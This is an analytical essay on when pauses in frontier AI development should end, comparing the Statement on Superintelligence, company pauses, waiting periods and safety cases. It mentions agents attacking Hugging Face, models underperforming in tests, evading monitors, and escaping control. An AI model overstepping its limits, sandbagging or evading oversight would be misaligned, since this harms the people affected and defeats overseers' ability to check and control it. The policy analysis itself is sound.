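Ending a pause after a set time easily passes the clarity test, but elapsed time is a poor guide to safety. A 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months, and developers could have spent that time buying chips instead of doing safety research. A technical condition, such as having a monitor that catches 99% of attempted sabotage, is closer to what people care about, but someone has to measure whether it has been met.

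When no measurement can settle a technical question, expert agreement is useful evidence, though it can be mistaken. Public consent is a separate condition that concerns whether the people who would bear a risk are willing to bear it. The public could vote for a dangerous system or reject one that has been proven safe.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, and tens of thousands of people signed it. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full one-sentence text, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions are met. One is a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the other is "strong public buy-in".

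The phrase "not lifted before" makes both conditions necessary but not sufficient. A government could accept that scientists and the public were satisfied and still keep the ban. Someone would have to decide to lift the ban, and the sentence doesn't specify who.

"Will be done safely" is a prediction about what developers will do. A scientist might believe that a careful laboratory could build a safe superintelligence but still expect the actual laboratories to neglect safety. That scientist would want rules and inspectors as well as a safe method. "Controllably" adds another requirement, because a system could be benevolent and still be impossible to switch off.

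The word "safely" doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5%. Since most of those experts thought such a catastrophe unlikely, someone could claim that a consensus on safety already existed, unless "safely" means a risk much smaller than 5%.

The word "scientific" doesn't specify whose opinion counts. Suppose 400 of 1,000 AI scientists work for developers and 95% of them expect a safe outcome, compared with 40% of the other 600, who have no commercial stake. Then 62% of all the scientists expect a safe outcome, but that majority depends on the developers' employees. The smallpox campaign avoided this problem by appointing its assessors before they reached a verdict.

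"Public buy-in" could mean a poll, an election or a referendum, in one country or in all of them. A commenter on plex's (2025) forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* quotes a poll in which 64% of people thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, while 5% supported the present fast, unregulated development. Many of the 64% might consent once experts agreed it was safe, so public buy-in may depend partly on expert consensus. Others might refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the loss of their jobs.

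In an Asia Times essay, one signatory describes the Statement as a call for a global ban, not a temporary pause. Someone who expects scientists to reach a consensus within ten years could sign the same Statement and consider it a pause.

### Slowing down without saying until when

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance "tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reports that the tools are for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary.

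The letter contains no exit condition because its signatories did not ask for a slowdown. Their end state is that the tools exist, with no standard for how good the tools must be. They also left "pace" undefined. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take it to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. A planner using that definition would still have to choose the jurisdiction and the capability level.

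In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk if it "bought us even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, and if developers used that time to improve alignment. Elapsed time alone can't show whether a slowdown has bought an extra year or two, because that depends on when critically capable models would have arrived without it, which nobody will observe. If they arrive in March 2029, someone who thinks they would otherwise have arrived in March 2027 will credit the slowdown with two years, while someone who thinks they would have arrived in December 2028 will credit it with three months.

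Amodei's working condition is a technical state. Companies would take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He says this pacing does not mean halting training. He wants the evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. He doesn't say how much alignment is adequate, so the evaluators could confirm only that a company had followed its own practices.

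### Pauses that companies judged for themselves

OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026 partly because of Astra's possible hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites an incident in which its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks. Testers later told the company that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and it released the model anyway. Better security had been enough to end the pause, even though it was still unclear whether Astra was safe.

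OpenAI paused again in September, stopping the training and testing of its most capable models. It committed to resuming only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI's own belief is enough to meet this condition. Barnett and Scher's Halt would instead end with "justified confidence", a standard that would let outsiders argue that a confident developer is wrong.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay published on 30 November, describes the September pause in the past tense but gives no end date. Since the company also released GPT-6.2 Astra that month, the pause had probably ended by then, at least in part. Without a date, outsiders cannot tell which safeguards were in place when the most advanced training resumed.

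Anthropic once committed to pausing if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that commitment in its February 2026 policy. In November it instead delayed one step, the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved this step from November to January and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The delay will therefore last at least six weeks, and Anthropic itself will judge whether progress is sufficient to end it.

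### Waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. Under the proposal, as quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to enhance the capabilities of later ones, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

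A waiting period is easy to check, but its length is a poor measure of the time gained. Lifland, who models AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this last figure is slightly too low, and he calls the other estimates highly uncertain.

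Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait per model generation absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to the level he fears, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

### The conditions side by side

| Text or pause | Condition | Threshold | Scope | How long it must hold | Evidence | Judge |
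|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists expect safety and control; the public accepts | "Broad", "strong" | Superintelligence | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Tools for slowing down exist | Not stated | Automated AI development, internationally | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei, September | Companies have aligned and safeguarded their models | "Adequate time" | The leading companies first | Not stated | What evaluators see from inside | Outside evaluators |
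| OpenAI's September pause | Additional safeguards | OpenAI's confidence | Its most capable models | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's pledge, dropped in February | Adequate safeguards | "Adequate" | Its own models | Not stated | Its own assessments | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's delay | Progress on safety and security | Anthropic's satisfaction, after at least six weeks | One pretraining run | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic |
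| Proposed waiting period | Time has passed | 60 to 90 days | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Does not apply | Dates and records of use | An agency, which can extend it |
| Barnett and Scher's Halt | Development can resume without catastrophic risk | "Justified confidence" | The most advanced AI, worldwide | Not stated | Not stated | The field, with no named body |

Nobody specifies how long a technical state or an agreement must last, so a scientific consensus that lasted only a week would satisfy the Statement. A rule modeled on the smallpox campaign's two-year wait might require the safeguards to work on existing models for six months before developers train a stronger one.

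Most of these texts also describe only how a successful pause would end. Lifland covers failure as well. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. This plan is clearer than most, but someone would also have to judge whether China's leaders are determined to race, and a government tired of pausing would have a motive to decide that they are.

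MIRI's governance team drafted a treaty in November 2025 to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence. That word implies that creating it may eventually stop being premature, and the exit condition would have to define when.

### Safety cases as an exit condition

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. Somebody therefore has to decide which risks are unacceptable before anyone can judge the argument.

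*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) explains how a safety case could govern a pause. Before deploying a model, a company would have to argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors were not convinced, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. The burden of proof would be on the developer, so an unresolved question would prolong the pause. Under OpenAI's September condition, by contrast, the company could resume as soon as it had no more doubts of its own.

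A case for resuming training is harder to make than a case for deploying a model, because testers can't examine a system that doesn't exist yet. A developer might have to establish claims like the following.

| Claim | Possible evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The new system will stay below a stated level of ability | Forecasts from smaller models, tests at intervals during training | A sudden jump in ability, or a system that underperforms in tests |
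| Monitors will notice if it misbehaves | Trials in which testers plant misbehaviour | Misbehaviour of a kind the testers did not imagine |
| Nobody can steal it, and it cannot escape | Attempts by hired hackers | A flaw that only the new system could find |
| Staff will stop the training if anything goes wrong | Drills, and written authority to stop | Commercial pressure on whoever has the authority |

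All four claims have to hold. If each is 95% likely and they are independent, the chance that they all hold is about 81%. Auditors who approved each claim separately might not notice that they had accepted nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one was false. One false claim might not cause a disaster, since a stolen model might do little harm and staff might catch what a monitor missed. But if the claims depend on one another, a single mistake could make several false. For example, a system far more capable than forecast could both evade the monitors and find a flaw in the security.

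OpenAI's November essay proposes a similar approach for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building systems that cross each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal builds on an essay by Pachocki, who wants developers to agree in advance how to measure progress and how much monitoring must improve before each step.

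One proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely pieces. Developers could compare perplexities if they used the same texts and divided them into pieces the same way. But further training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone would miss some dangerous progress. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

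A company can produce a safety case without thinking hard about safety. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors, and that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. AI companies could easily make the same assumption about a family of models that had not yet caused a catastrophe.

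Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous development would continue with the auditors' approval. He also objects that a rule about deployment ignores other dangers, such as the theft of research that helps others build a dangerous model. He compares waiting for a safety case to fail with braking only at the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

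A rule that covered training and security as well as deployment would largely answer the objection about other dangers. The objection about unconvincing cases is harder to answer. If auditors were strict, companies could not resume until somebody worked out how to write a convincing case, which might take many years, but if auditors were lenient, the rule would have little effect. Lifland accepts that contested judgements are unavoidable at present, but he still wants governments to have the power to block training because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

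Lenient auditing would be riskier if developers could apply repeatedly. Suppose auditors wrongly accept the case for a dangerous system 10% of the time, and a developer submits seven versions of the case that the auditors judge independently. The chance that they accept at least one is about 52%. Auditors could reduce this chance by reconsidering a case only if the developer had changed the system or its safeguards, not just the argument.

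### Pauses that might never end

Some critics expect any serious pause to become permanent. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that recent progress depends on growing investment, which depends on momentum. If a pause broke that momentum, funding would collapse, and AI would advance only through the slow improvement of chips. On this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate existential risk now.

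80,000 Hours points out that companies could stop building more powerful systems and still let people use existing ones, which have barely begun to change medicine and the economy. Companies would keep much of their income, so funding need not collapse, though investors who paid for rapid growth might still leave.

Others would accept a pause that never ended. The leaders of OpenAI write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. For anyone who agrees, a condition that is never met because safe superintelligence is impossible works as intended, but one that is never met because of its wording is flawed. A planner can check the wording by imagining that a safe method exists and asking whether the condition would then be met. "Proof that nothing can go wrong" would fail this check, since Amodei is surely right that nobody can reduce risk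 to zero. The Statement's condition might also fail if scientists with a stake in the outcome refused to agree that the method was safe.

The rule for what happens when states disagree may matter more than the condition for ending the pause. Suppose five states review a pause treaty, and each independently has a 70% chance of voting for any given motion. The chance that all five vote for it is about 17%. The treaty therefore has an 83% chance of ending at the first review if renewing it requires unanimity, but an 83% chance of surviving if lifting it does. The clause that sets this rule may get less attention than the definition of "safe".

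### Companies that decide when they are satisfied

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it starts. Anthropic also decides what counts as capabilities research, which its 14-day wait forbids, and what counts as safety research, which the wait allows. The post nonetheless argues that the company did move something, because it mentioned a delay in its October stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

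This reply is weaker than it may seem, because investors' lawyers, or the METR evaluators whom Anthropic agreed to admit in October, might confirm that a delay happened but don't decide whether it was long enough. A planner who wants an independent judge has to give someone outside the company the authority to extend the pause as well as the right to monitor it.

If each company decides for itself when to resume, the most optimistic one will resume first. If six developers pause and each has an independent 15% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to continue, the chance that at least one does so is about 62%. The others then have a commercial reason to follow. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Under such a policy, one careless release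 could end a pause before any developer had met the technical condition for resuming.

OpenAI now cites the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as an argument for common standards, which would let a company be careful without falling behind. Such standards would help only if companies didn't judge their own compliance. It is reasonable to have developers write the argument for resuming, since they know their systems better than any outsider, and to have someone else judge it.

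### What another year of waiting is worth

Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn that a slowdown could delay new cures and abundant robotic labour. They still want the United States to prepare for one, in case the risks of automated AI research turn out to be serious. Leicht thinks that halting AI progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. The position may be worse partly because chips could improve during the pause. If computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years, a developer that resumed after five years could train with four times as much computing power for the same money. Its first new system might be a much bigger jump than its safeguards had ever handled. Ending the pause in stages, with a check after each modest increase in scale, would reduce this danger.

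When a pause should end also depends on how much harm the delay does, so people who agree about the risk can disagree about when to resume. Suppose, with invented numbers, that resuming today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that each year of safety research removes a quarter of the remaining risk. The first year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, the second by 3.75, and the third by about 2.8. If a year's delay does as much harm as one percentage point of risk, waiting is worthwhile for six years, after which the remaining risk is about 3.6%. If a year's delay does a tenth as much harm, waiting is worthwhile for 14 years, after which the remaining risk is about 0.4%.

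Two officials who accepted the same forecast could disagree by eight years about when to end the pause because they weigh diseases and lost growth differently. In this example, the pause ends when another year would no longer reduce risk enough to justify the delay. This condition depends on how fast the risk is falling, not on how much remains, so a planner would also need an upper limit on the remaining risk. Otherwise, the pause would end whenever research stalled, even if the risk were still 20%.

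It is unclear whether research would stall during a pause. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could have learned little about alignment from them. He says researchers can learn a lot from current models about what can go wrong. If he is right, a pause is most useful when there are models worth studying, but in a long pause researchers might eventually learn all they can from the existing ones. Governments would then have to choose between building a slightly more capable system to study and accepting that the pause might not end.
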